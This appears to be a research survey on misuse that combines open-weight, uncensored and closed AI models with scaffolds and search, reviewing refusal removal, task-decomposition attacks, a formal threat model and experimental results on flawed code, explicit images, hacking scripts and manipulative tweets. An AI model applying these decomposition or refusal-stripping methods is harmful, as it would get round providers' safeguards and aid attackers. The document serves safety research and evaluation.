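# Combining open-weight models with closed models, search and scaffolds in misuse

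## Open-weight models, closed models and the tools around them

AI models differ in what they can do and which requests they refuse, and a person with a harmful purpose can use several together. The typical combination is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and a closed model, which people can use only through its provider's service. The attacker may add a search engine, a specialist tool or a scaffold, which is software that lets a model carry out multi-step tasks. Such combinations matter for AI safety because developers mostly test one model at a time, and a model that looks harmless in its own test may still provide what another model lacks.

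### Weights and control

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model produces useful text, and they then largely determine how it responds to a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a computer powerful enough to run them can use the model without anything more from the company that made it.

As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out, most developers of these models publish the weights without the training code or data, so "open-weight" is more accurate than the common label "open source". Access to closed models varies. Some companies offer only a chat application, others let programmers send requests through code, and a few let customers fine-tune (train further) a model. All of these models count as closed because the weights stay on the company's machines.

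Most of a closed provider's safeguards depend on users reaching the model through the provider. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes these safeguards. The provider can check who its customers are, filter inputs and outputs, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. If someone finds a weakness, the provider can roll out a fix to every user at once.

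Anthropic released a single model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, users who set off Fable's classifiers (automated filters for dangerous requests) are visibly switched to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

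A developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up all of this. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that people can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. Hosting sites can delete a model's page. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misusers, though a motivated person will usually find another copy. Open weights also have benefits, because hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own computers and researchers can examine a model's internals, which they cannot do through a provider's interface.

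### Refusals and how people remove them

One safeguard is part of the weights. After the first stage of training on text, developers usually train a model further to decline harmful requests. This refusal training changes the weights, so a downloaded model also declines such requests, at least at first.

Someone who can change a model's weights can undo its refusal training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an explanation by Jain and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, and that a little more training can bring a hidden ability back. Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning, so anyone with the weights can train in the opposite direction, or can edit the weights directly to suppress the internal signal that accompanies a refusal. The second method is called "abliteration"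 and produces "abliterated" models. An uncensored model is an open-weight model altered by either of these methods, or by another, so that it no longer refuses.

The alteration need not make the model worse. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried it at OpenAI on gpt-oss, the company's own open-weight model, before its release. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, while the model kept its performance on a benchmark of difficult science questions. OpenAI's engineers are of course better at this than most attackers. But most attackers can skip the work, since a skilled team can strip a model once and upload the result for everybody else. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models on the sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164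 compressed copies, many of them small enough for consumer hardware. (These are counts of repositories, so the same weights can appear more than once.)

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, so far without much success. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed such protections. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better, because it leaves much less knowledge for later fine-tuning to revive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites O'Brien and colleagues, who found that a model trained without text on biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach it that material as models with protections added after training.

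A helpful-only model is a developer's internal version without refusals, used to measure capability. It behaves much like an uncensored model. Malicious fine-tuning is further training of an open-weight model to remove refusals or to raise a dangerous capability. Wallace and colleagues did both, and assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

### Scaffolds, search and specialist tools

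A language model on its own takes text and returns text. A scaffold is software that runs the model in a loop. The model proposes a step, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. The scaffold can also store notes, so the work can continue beyond one exchange. People usually call a model that works this way an agent.

Scaffolds are ordinary programs, separate from any particular model. An attacker can take a scaffold written for a closed model and swap in an uncensored one, or have the scaffold send some steps to one model and some to another. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model, and classed 411 of them as explicitly malicious. The other three quarters could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. Many of the 1,643 are plain chatbots, so the total doesn't show how many attack scaffolds there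 are.

Web search adds facts that the weights do not contain. This is a problem for the defence of leaving dangerous material out of training because, as Tse and colleagues warn, a model that never learned a fact can still use it once a search has fetched it. Specialist tools do a narrow job better than a general model. They include models trained on biological data and programs that security professionals use to look for software flaws.

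These ingredients do not help equally, so it is useful to separate them when reading an experiment. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a web browser for biology and a command-line terminal for cybersecurity. They concentrated on browsing because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that it substantially raises scores on tests of biological risk. They also briefly tried additional scaffolding in cybersecurity and found that it made very little difference. A weak result with one scaffold is little evidence about how a better one would perform, but it is some evidence against assuming that any added software makes a model more dangerous.

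### Skill and compliance

To be useful to an attacker, a model must be able to do the job and must agree to do it. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure the two separately and multiply them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. Its questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. The researchers then remove the refusals, measure again, and call the difference the "safety gap". In the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with models from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, the gap widened with size because refusals had been holding back more in the more capable models. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is rough. With four options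 per question, a model that knows nothing but always complies would score about 0.25 by guessing.

Multiplying a model's accuracy by its compliance rate is mainly useful for showing that a model can be safe either because it refuses harmful requests or because it lacks skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed model gets 90% of the questions right and complies with 2% of harmful requests, while a small uncensored model gets 50% right and complies with everything. The products are 0.018 and 0.50, both below the 0.90 that a fully compliant model as accurate as the closed one would score.

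Closed models tend to refuse misuse tasks they have the skill to do, while uncensored open-weight models comply but are less capable. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave 130 hacking tasks to closed and open-weight models of the time. The closed models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, refused at least 96% of the time. The two open-weight Mistral models responded 99% of the time, but the better one, working alone, solved only about 11% of the tasks.

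Removing a model's refusals does not give it skills it lacks. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked three sizes of one open-weight coding model to insert a specified flaw into safe code, which is a way to make training examples for programs that detect such flaws. At first, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, refused every request, and the smallest, with 3 billion, refused almost none. After the researchers removed the refusals, the largest succeeded in 88–97% of cases and the smallest in 25–48%. They tested only one kind of flaw in one programming language, so the exact figures may not apply more widely. The middle model, with 7 billion parameters, did about as well as the largest, which suggests that for an easy enough task, an attacker does not need to make up for any missing skill.

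The gap between open-weight and closed models depends on which ones are compared. On cybersecurity, AISI put the best open-weight models of mid-2026 only 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones. Those open-weight models are very large, though, and Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. The uncensored models that people share are often much smaller. 10a Labs found that 41% of the ones it counted had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop. A hobbyist with a laptop therefore has more to gain from a closed model's help than a well-funded group that can run the best open-weight model.

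### Why an attacker might use both

A user can get that help without tricking the closed model, because the difficult parts of many harmful projects are harmless in themselves and the objectionable parts are easy. Splitting a task into subtasks, which may then go to different models, accounts or tools, is called task decomposition.

In a fairly mild experiment, Jones and colleagues combined a weak open-weight model, Mistral 7B, with a stronger closed model, Claude 3 Opus. The goal was to write tweets that would lower a particular person's opinion of a politician, given that person's past tweets. The weak model first generated three harmless tasks that also required drawing conclusions from someone's tweets. The closed model did those tasks, and the weak model then wrote the manipulative tweets using the closed model's answers as examples. The pair did better than either model alone, by 5%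 when the tweets had to sway one person and by 33% when the same tweets had to sway two people at once, which is harder.

The experiment is poor evidence about persuasion because GPT-4 played the targets, and their tweet histories came from accounts in a Russian disinformation operation. It is better evidence about how the work can be divided between models. The closed model's provider would have seen only requests for harmless analysis, so the model would have helped even if it refused every harmful request.

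### Why developers test one model at a time

A developer's safety policy sets limits for its own model because that is the model it has to make decisions about. Jones and colleagues observe that the published policies of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic assess the misuse potential of individual models. Assessing combinations would also be less practical, since twenty models make 190 possible pairs, even without scaffolds or search engines, and the list changes every month.

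According to Dombrowski and colleagues, developers of open-weight models typically tested only the version they were about to publish, with its refusals in place. Such tests can badly understate what a modified model can do. On one long-answer biology test, the release version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues report that after malicious fine-tuning, the model scored above the human experts.

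OpenAI tested the altered versions before it released gpt-oss, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* now treats such testing as a requirement of any worst-case assessment. In the OpenAI study, Wallace and colleagues did not test gpt-oss together with a closed model. They used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed model o3 as a stand-in for the most that an attacker could get by tricking a closed model or splitting up a task. This is a sensible shortcut, but it measures one strong model without refusals, not how much gpt-oss gains from the ordinary o3, which does refuse. The stand-in is a true upper limit only if gpt-oss and a closed model together can never do better than the stronger of the two.

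Uplift is the increase in what a person or system can do when a given model or tool is added. Researchers often measure it by comparing a group given the model with a group given only other resources, such as the internet. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what attackers could already do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) makes this comparison for biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, and the company concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance the state of the art among open models. An estimate of marginal risk depends on the counterfactual baseline, which is the set of models, tools and information that attackers are assumed to have without the release. Jones and colleagues point out that each new model creates new combinations with all the models already available, so the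 estimate can also go out of date.

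## A formal model of an attacker who can choose among several models

A threat model states what an attacker wants, what the attacker can use and what counts as success. Jones and colleagues wrote one for an attacker with access to several AI models. It has these parts:

- M, the set of models the attacker can use. Each model m in the set turns a prompt x into an output o.
- r, a test for the malicious output. r(o) = 1 if the output is what the attacker wants, such as a working hacking script, and r(o) = 0 if it is not.
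- τ (the Greek letter tau), the transcript, which lists the model, prompt and output of every earlier turn.
- a, the attacker's strategy for choosing the next model and prompt.
- N, the limit on the number of turns.

At turn n, the strategy takes the set of models, the transcript and the test, and gives a prompt and a model:

a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ)

The chosen model returns an output, oₙ = mₙ(xₙ). If r(oₙ) = 1, the attacker has succeeded. If not, the turn goes into the transcript and the attacker tries again, up to N times.

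The strategy can depend on earlier answers, so the definition covers both plans fixed in advance and agents that change their plans as they go. It isn't limited to language models. Jones and colleagues included image generators, and a search engine would also fit because it turns an input into an output.

If M contains only one model, or several copies of one model, the choice of model makes no difference, and the threat model reduces to the usual question of whether someone can misuse that model. Adding models helps the attacker only if they have different strengths. Usually one is more skilled and the other refuses less, but other differences can also help. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, point out that an attacker with an uncensored copy of a closed model's exact weights could still gain from using the provider's version, because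 it might run a hundred times faster or come with better tools.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Jones and colleagues call a model "safe" with respect to a malicious task if it fails to accomplish the task on its own, whether it refuses or tries and fails. Developers test for roughly this property, but two models that are each safe by this definition can still accomplish the task together.

### Why the attacker needs limits

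The threat model is useful only if there is something the attacker cannot do alone. An attacker who has already written a malicious script can ask any model to copy it out, and the output will pass the test. Access to one model would then appear as dangerous as access to twenty.

Jones and colleagues describe two situations in which attackers have such limits. In the first, the misuse has to run automatically, so a person must choose a strategy ahead of time and cannot step in to fix mistakes. In the second, the models are superhuman and produce things that no human attacker could. The researchers mostly study the first. An expert could have written many of the scripts in the hacking experiment by hand, so the results are better evidence about doing such work cheaply and in bulk than about what new things a novice could do.

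The limit on turns is needed for a similar reason. With unlimited turns and a free test, an attacker could keep asking until almost any model happened to produce the right output. Experimenters therefore limit the number of turns. Brown and colleagues allowed twelve calls to the stronger model per question. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave an open-weight model up to three attempts at a hacking task, with 15 or 20 rounds per attempt depending on the benchmark.

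Researchers can also assume limits on an attacker's money and expertise. In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not train a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on the released one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes six attributes for describing possible attackers before an open-weight release, so that developers test for the attackers they are worried about.

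Combining models may still work for an attacker who finds it too difficult to write a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into answering a request it should refuse), because the closed model only receives requests that its rules allow it to answer. A good enough jailbreak would make the second model unnecessary, and Jones and colleagues accept that better jailbreaks might have beaten their combinations on some tasks. But they hold the attacker's strength fixed, and argue that human attackers have fixed strength too.

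The threat model assumes that the attacker has the test r and can apply it at every turn, which is generous to the attacker. This is often realistic for a computer program, since the attacker can run it to see whether it works, but testing a laboratory procedure might take weeks of skilled work.

### Why checking single outputs cannot guarantee safety

The idea that harmless answers can add up to a harmful one is older than this threat model. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a filter that checks each text a model produces. The filter lets a text through if it belongs to a set of permitted texts, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted one, such as a refusal.

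They give several reasons why such a filter cannot guarantee safety. One is that a user might have asked for the answer in a private code. Any harmless-looking text could then be an encoded version of a forbidden one, and a filter without the key could guarantee catching every encoded text only by blocking everything. The proof assumes a model that can apply any code accurately, which the models of 2023 often could not do. Another reason is that Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no general procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is permissible. The researchers acknowledge that this does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory.

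Their third argument is the most relevant to combinations of models. They write a forbidden text w as a set of permitted pieces, e₁ to eₙ, put together according to a structure S:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. Many of its functions are harmless on their own, so an attacker can ask for each one in a separate conversation and assemble them elsewhere. The filter checks each piece without access to the overall structure, so it can classify every piece correctly and still fail to prevent the harm. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests "mosaic prompts". They credit Isaac Asimov with a very similar idea, a loophole in his laws of robotics by which several robots each do something apparently innocent and together poison a person.

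The attacker has to know the structure, though, and which pieces to ask for. For example, a model that will output any letter of the alphabet has, in a sense, provided all the pieces of every forbidden text, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't already know what order to put them in.

In this early version, the attacker has only the filtered model, so every piece must be permissible. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) keeps this condition when it defines a decomposition attack as a series of requests that together accomplish a harmful aim, although none does so alone. Jones and colleagues drop the condition because their attacker also has a weak model that does not refuse. Some pieces can then be openly malicious as long as they are easy, which makes many more tasks possible.

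Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, turned the argument into something measurable. They distinguish a "security adversary", who tries to make a model produce a particular forbidden output, from an "inferential adversary", who tries to learn something forbidden from any outputs at all. A jailbreak either works or doesn't. An inferential adversary can learn a little from each answer, so the researchers measure how much the answers, taken together, change what the attacker's own model believes:

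leakage = p(after) × log( p(after) / p(before) )

Here p is the probability the attacker's model assigns to the correct answer of a forbidden question, before and after it consults the other model. The logarithm measures the relative increase. Multiplying by p(after) gives more weight to cases where the attacker ends up fairly sure. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first scores about 1.98 (with natural logarithms) and the second about 0.02. Knowledge the attacker's model already had adds nothing to the score.

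The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that a safety filter had flagged. A small open-weight model, Mistral 7B, scored 0.95 on average when it asked a larger model harmless-looking sub-questions, and 0.43 when it used an automated jailbreaking method. On chemistry questions the scores were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

They also worked out how much usefulness a provider would sacrifice to guarantee a limit on total leakage. If the provider limits the leakage of each answer to ε, then k answers leak at most k × ε in total, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. To keep the total low, the provider must make ε very small. One way is to return the real answer only some of the time and a blank otherwise. As an invented example, suppose the worst single answer would leak 0.5 and the provider wants to limit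 the total over ten answers to 0.1. Ignoring the extra term, each answer may leak 0.01 on average, so the provider can return only 2% of real answers (0.01 / 0.5). Honest users asking the same kinds of questions would lose 98% of the benefit.

Nobody would want to use such a service, but the calculation is for a guarantee against the worst possible attacker. A provider that only wants to make misuse slower and more expensive can keep its service much more useful, and Glukhov and colleagues (2023) recommend ordinary security measures such as access controls and user monitoring. Checking single outputs is also the right approach in some cases. The essay *AI safety is not a model property* argues that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, but makes an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

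### An invented example with two subtasks

All the numbers in this example are invented. A malicious task has a hard part that is harmless in itself and an easy part that is openly malicious, and the attacker needs both. The closed model succeeds at the hard part 90% of the time and the uncensored open-weight model 10% of the time. On the easy part, the closed model would succeed 95% of the time if it tried, but it complies with only 1% of requests. The open-weight model always complies and succeeds 70% of the time. We also assume that success on one part does not change the chance of success on the other, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

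| | Hard, harmless part | Easy, malicious part | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model alone | 90% | 1% × 95% = 0.95% | about 0.9% |
| Open-weight model alone | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| Each model on its better part | 90% (closed) | 70% (open-weight) | 63% |

Brown and colleagues define uplift as the attacker's success rate with the stronger model's help minus the weak model's success rate when asked directly. If the open-weight model does no better or worse when asked for the whole task at once, the uplift here is 63 − 7 = 56 percentage points. (How much of this to count as the marginal risk of either model depends on which one attackers already had.)

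Better refusals would not help in this example. If the closed model complied with none of the malicious requests instead of 1%, its success rate alone would fall to zero, but the pair would still reach 63%. The refusals do lower the attacker's success rate somewhat, since a closed model that never refused would reach 90% × 95%, or about 86%, by itself. But most of the protection they seem to give disappears once the attacker has another model for the easy part.

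The open-weight model's 7% is already based on doing the two parts separately, so the increase to 63% comes from using a second model, not from splitting up the task. Jones and colleagues made the same comparison in their experiments by having one model do all the subtasks.

The result also depends on the limit on turns. If the attacker can make three independent attempts and recognise a success, the pair's chance rises to about 95% and the open-weight model's to about 20%. With a hundred attempts, the open-weight model alone would succeed more than 99.9% of the time and would hardly need help. Assuming independent attempts overstates the attacker's chances, since a model that lacks a skill tends to fail in the same way each time.

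The two parts may not be independent either. An excellent answer from the closed model might be too complicated for the open-weight model to adapt, which would lower the 70%, while a clear answer might serve as a good example and raise it.

### When combining gains nothing

Combining models can help only with certain tasks. Brown and colleagues wanted questions that weak models get wrong, that a closed model refuses, and that a strong model could answer if it were willing. They began with 4,800 machine-written candidates. Strong models agreed on the answers to 4,042, and a closed model refused 1,227 of those. After the researchers removed the questions that weak models could answer, 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity. So for most of the refused questions, an attacker with a weak open-weight model would not have needed the closed model. But these were multiple-choice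 questions, and answering them is much easier than carrying out a project.

Splitting a task can worsen the attacker's results if the closed model is willing to answer. Brown and colleagues found that breaking up questions GPT-4.1 would answer directly gave worse results than simply asking them. In the invented example, a fully compliant closed model would reach 86% alone, but the pair would reach only 63%.

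Suppose instead that both parts are openly malicious. The closed model, still complying 1% of the time, would succeed at the hard part only 0.9% of the time (90% × 1%), compared with 10% for the open-weight model. The attacker's best option is to use the open-weight model for both parts, which returns the overall success rate to 7%. If only the hard part were malicious, the closed model could do the easy part, but the pair would still succeed only 9.5% of the time (10% × 95%).

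Russinovich and colleagues found something like this when an uncensored open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, consulted closed models about eight steps of a hypothetical biological attack. An AI judge scored the answers out of 100, using criteria written by a human expert. On a laboratory-science step with many legitimate uses, the score rose from 75.7 with the scaffold alone to 89.3 with help from GPT-5.5 and 91.0 with help from Grok-4.3. On a later step, where the purpose is clear from the questions, the score barely changed, from 78.1 with the scaffold alone to 77.8 with GPT-5.5 and 78.7 with Grok-4.3. Gains also tended to be smaller on steps where GPT-5.5's filters blocked many of the questions. Because Grok-4.3 was both a consultant and the judge, and a better written answer does not necessarily mean a more capable attacker, the contrast between steps is more informative than the scores.

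Combining also fails if the attacker cannot join the pieces. The 63% in the example assumes that joining always works. If it works only with probability j, the pair succeeds with probability 63% × j. If pieces made by the open-weight model alone always join, the pair does better than that model's 7% only when j is above about 11%.

Some open-weight models are very bad at using a closed model's help. Russinovich and colleagues selected hacking tasks that an open-weight model had failed without help, using the same scaffold, and that a closed model could solve but refused when given an added safety instruction. They then let the open-weight model consult the closed one. On a benchmark of security puzzles, Gemma-4-31B solved 8 of its 14 tasks with help from GPT-5.5, while the smaller Gemma-4-12B solved 2 of its 21. On a second benchmark, which requires working attacks on real software, another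 open-weight model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, solved none of 22 tasks with help from GPT-5.5 and none of 13 with help from Claude Opus 4.8.

A model's skill alone does not fully explain these differences. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 of the 43 tasks on the second benchmark without help. When they could consult GPT-5.5, Gemma solved 3 of the 9 tasks selected for it and Qwen solved none of 9. The samples are small, but using help well seems to be partly a separate ability.

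In the example, an attacker who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one still has a 63% chance on a single attempt, but making three attempts no longer raises it to 95%, because the attacker does not know which of the three results to use. Long projects are harder still. If a project has ten hard parts and the closed model gets each right 90% of the time, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time, and the attacker cannot find any faulty parts to replace them. An answer that the attacker cannot check may be useless if acting on a wrong one is dangerous or would expose the attacker.

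Muse-Glimmer-30B had trouble with both joining and judging. Gemma-4-31B solved one task with three consultations, but Muse failed it in all three of its attempts with Claude Opus 4.8, after 18, 21 and 27 consultations. Muse repeatedly asked the closed model to read files that only Muse could open, and kept asking about points that earlier answers had settled.

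## Splitting a harmful task between two models

Jones and colleagues tested their threat model in four experiments, using systems available in April and May 2024. The closed models were three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from weakest to strongest) and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. The open-weight models were Meta's Llama 2 in three sizes, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B (both from the French company Mistral), and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5. They used the ordinary public versions of the language models, with whatever refusal training those came with, which affected some of the results.

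### Two ways to divide the work

In manual decomposition, a person finds a natural way to split the task. The closed model does the hard but harmless part, and the open-weight model turns the result into something harmful. The person only has to find the split once and can then apply it automatically to hundreds of similar tasks.

When a task had no obvious split, the researchers used automated decomposition, as in the tweet experiment. The open-weight model proposes three related harmless tasks, the closed model solves them, and the open-weight model uses the solutions as examples when it attempts the original task. The solutions don't have to appear in the final output. This method leaves the open-weight model's weights unchanged, whereas training it on a closed model's answers would change them.

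A pair of models may do better than either model alone because the second model supplies a missing skill, or only because several simple requests are easier than one complicated request. To separate these explanations, Jones and colleagues also tested each language model alone. They gave it the whole task in a single request, and separately they split the task as they would for a pair but had the same model do every subtask. The difference between these two results is the effect of splitting, and any further improvement with a pair is the effect of the second model.

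### Programs with a deliberate flaw

In the first experiment, the attacker wants to contribute a working program to an open-source project, but with a security flaw that the attacker can exploit later. Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 programming problems, at about the level of an advanced class, and suggested three flaws for each, for a total of 300 cases. The closed model wrote an ordinary program without being told about the flaw, and the open-weight model then added the flaw. GPT-4 graded the results, counting a program as a success only if it worked without further changes and contained the requested flaw in exploitable form.

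| Open-weight model | Alone, one request | Alone, task split | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 39.0% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 42.0% | 40.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 24.3% | 29.7% | 31.3% |

Sonnet and Opus scored zero alone, however the researchers asked. Haiku scored zero with one request and 3.0% with the task split.

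Llama 2 70B is the clearest case of a model that gained a skill from its partner. When given the whole task at once, it failed to return a script 46% of the time, which the researchers counted as refusing. When it did both halves of the split task itself, that rate fell to 3%, but its success rate rose by only about one percentage point, so refusals were not what limited its success. When it had a program from Opus to edit, it succeeded 42.7% of the time.

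Splitting the task lowered Mistral 7B's success rate from 24.3% to 17.0% when it did both halves itself. The rate rose to 49.7% when Opus wrote the first program. Opus therefore added 32.7 points, but a comparison with the unsplit task alone would show a gain of only 25.4, because it would include the 7.3-point loss from splitting.

The same arithmetic explains why Mixtral gained nothing from Haiku. Splitting the task lowered its score by 9.0 points and Haiku's help raised it by 8.0, so the pair scored 24.3%, against 25.3% for Mixtral alone with one request. The standard error of each score is about 2.5 points, so this is no real difference.

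Jones and colleagues conclude that the risk grows as either model gets stronger, but their evidence is fairly weak for the closed model. Four of the five open-weight models did best with Opus, but usually not by much. Llama 2 70B scored 39.0% with Haiku, the weakest Claude model, and only 3.7 points more with Opus. A provider that restricted Opus but left Haiku available to everyone would have prevented very little of this misuse.

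The choice of open-weight model mattered far more. With Opus as the partner, success ranged from 4.0% to 49.7%, and it did not simply rise with the strength of the open-weight model. Mistral 7B reached 49.7% and Mixtral only 31.3%, even though the two were about equal when given the whole task in one request and Mixtral was clearly better at writing hacking scripts in a later experiment. Refusals can't be the reason, because both models almost always returned a script. The gap may arise because editing an existing program without breaking it is a different skill from writing one.

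Llama 2 13B did worse than the smaller Llama 2 7B because it refused more often. With a Claude partner, the 13B model refused about 84% of the time and the 7B model about 47%. When they did return a script, their success rates were similar, at roughly 16% and 18%. An attacker could remove these refusals, so the table probably understates what the two smaller Llama models could contribute.

### Explicit images

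The second experiment also used a manual split. The attacker wanted realistic images of naked adults doing a particular activity. DALL-E 3 generated a clothed version, and a variant of Stable Diffusion made for editing images altered it. The experiment used three sets of 100 captions. The researchers judged the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each one. To count as a success, an image had to be high quality, show the right activity and include nudity.

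| Captions | Stable Diffusion, one request | Stable Diffusion, generating then editing | Stable Diffusion editing DALL-E 3's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| General activities | 1% | 4% | 14% |
| Unrealistic settings, such as space | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| Yoga on a beach | 0% | 12% | 54% |

DALL-E 3 alone never got above 1%. It could not edit images through OpenAI's API at the time, so there is no split-task result for it.

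The results for the three sets are not directly comparable. In the second and third sets, which had the largest gains, the researchers worded the harmless request to make the later edit easier. Some of the difference between 14% and 54% may therefore come from the attacker's better planning rather than the subject of the images. In either case, OpenAI's safeguards would have had nothing explicit to detect.

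### Hacking scripts and manipulative tweets

The other two experiments used automated decomposition. One used the 130 hacking tasks that Sonnet and Opus nearly always refused. Opus had written the tasks, and GPT-4 judged whether each script would work. The researchers left out the Llama 2 models because the closed models' solutions were too long for those models to process.

Mixtral alone solved 10.8% of the tasks with one request and 8.5% when it also invented and solved the three practice tasks. With Opus's solutions to the practice tasks, it solved 21.5%, which is 28 tasks compared with 14 from one request. The difference is a little more than twice its standard error, so the improvement is probably real, but Mixtral still failed most of the tasks. Mistral 7B solved three tasks alone and between five and eight with a closed model as its partner, a difference that could easily be chance.

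Haiku is an exception because splitting helped it without a partner. It solved 3.8% of the tasks with one request and 10.8% after working through its own practice tasks, as many as Mixtral alone. Its refusal rate also fell from 85% to 55%, apparently because seeing its own harmless solutions made it more willing to answer the harmful request. Solutions from Opus raised its score to 13.1%, so a combination can also consist of two closed models from one company. Mixtral with Haiku scored higher, at 17.7%, although Haiku refused the hacking tasks more than half the time.

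A second model helped least in the tweet experiment, in which GPT-4 simulated the people being manipulated. The experiment used 100 combinations of a target and a politician, with three tweets for each, and another 100 in which each tweet had to work on two targets. A tweet succeeded if GPT-4 predicted that every target would engage with it and think less of the politician.

| | Mistral 7B, one request | Mistral 7B, task split | Mistral 7B with Opus |
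|---|---|---|---|
| One target | 47.3% | 68.0% | 71.7% |
| Two targets | 17.7% | 25.3% | 33.7% |

Opus alone scored zero. Jones and colleagues report that adding Opus improved on Mistral doing all the subtasks by 5% for one target and 33% for two, or 3.7 and 8.4 percentage points. For one target, splitting the task into subtasks had already added 20.7 points, and the 3.7 from Opus is about the size of its standard error. An attacker with Mistral 7B could therefore have got nearly all of the benefit in that case without sending anything to a closed model. The researchers take the larger gain for two targets as a sign that combining models matters more for harder tasks. That may be true, but they tested only this pair of models. The tweet histories were so long that the researchers quickly reached the providers' usage limits, and testing a single closed model took days.

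### Limits of the four experiments

AI models wrote the problems in three of the experiments and graded the answers in three. Jones and colleagues did this because having experts label 12,000 programs would have been too expensive, and they mention that some of their team had trouble judging the programs without a model's help. They found the machine-written problems somewhat less varied than human ones would have been. Their margins of error treat the 300 programs as independent, although each set of three shares a programming problem, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

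Random grading errors would affect single models and pairs alike. A more serious possibility is that GPT-4, the grader, favours the pairs. Jones and colleagues reply that in the hacking and tweet experiments, the same open-weight model wrote the final text in both conditions. This is a good reply for those two experiments but a weaker one for the flawed programs, where much of the final text could be Claude's own code and GPT-4 might mistake polish for correctness. The image experiment used human judges and found the same pattern. It would also take a very large bias to explain a jump from 3% to 43%, though a smaller one could explain the 3.7-point gain for tweets.

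The percentages describe systems from the spring of 2024. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are much more capable than Claude 3 Opus, and an attacker with one of them could probably do most of these tasks without a closed model. The experiments are still useful evidence of how the division of labour works, but the 43% is not an estimate of present-day risk.

Jones and colleagues published a revised version at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2025. The models and results are the same, and the main changes are in the argument. They now consider defining a model as safe if it always refuses to produce malicious outputs, rather than if it cannot accomplish a malicious task alone. They reject this refusal-based definition as too strict, because a spell-checker would count as unsafe for correcting harmful text without refusing. They also find it too loose, because a powerful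 new model that refused every harmful request would count as safe even if combining it with existing open-weight models made new kinds of harm possible. They argue for treating safety as a property of the whole ecosystem of models.

The revised version also discusses a defence in which a platform such as GitHub would use strong models to scan uploaded code for deliberate flaws. This would be expensive and would need many companies to take part, and it wouldn't catch a script that the attacker runs without uploading it.

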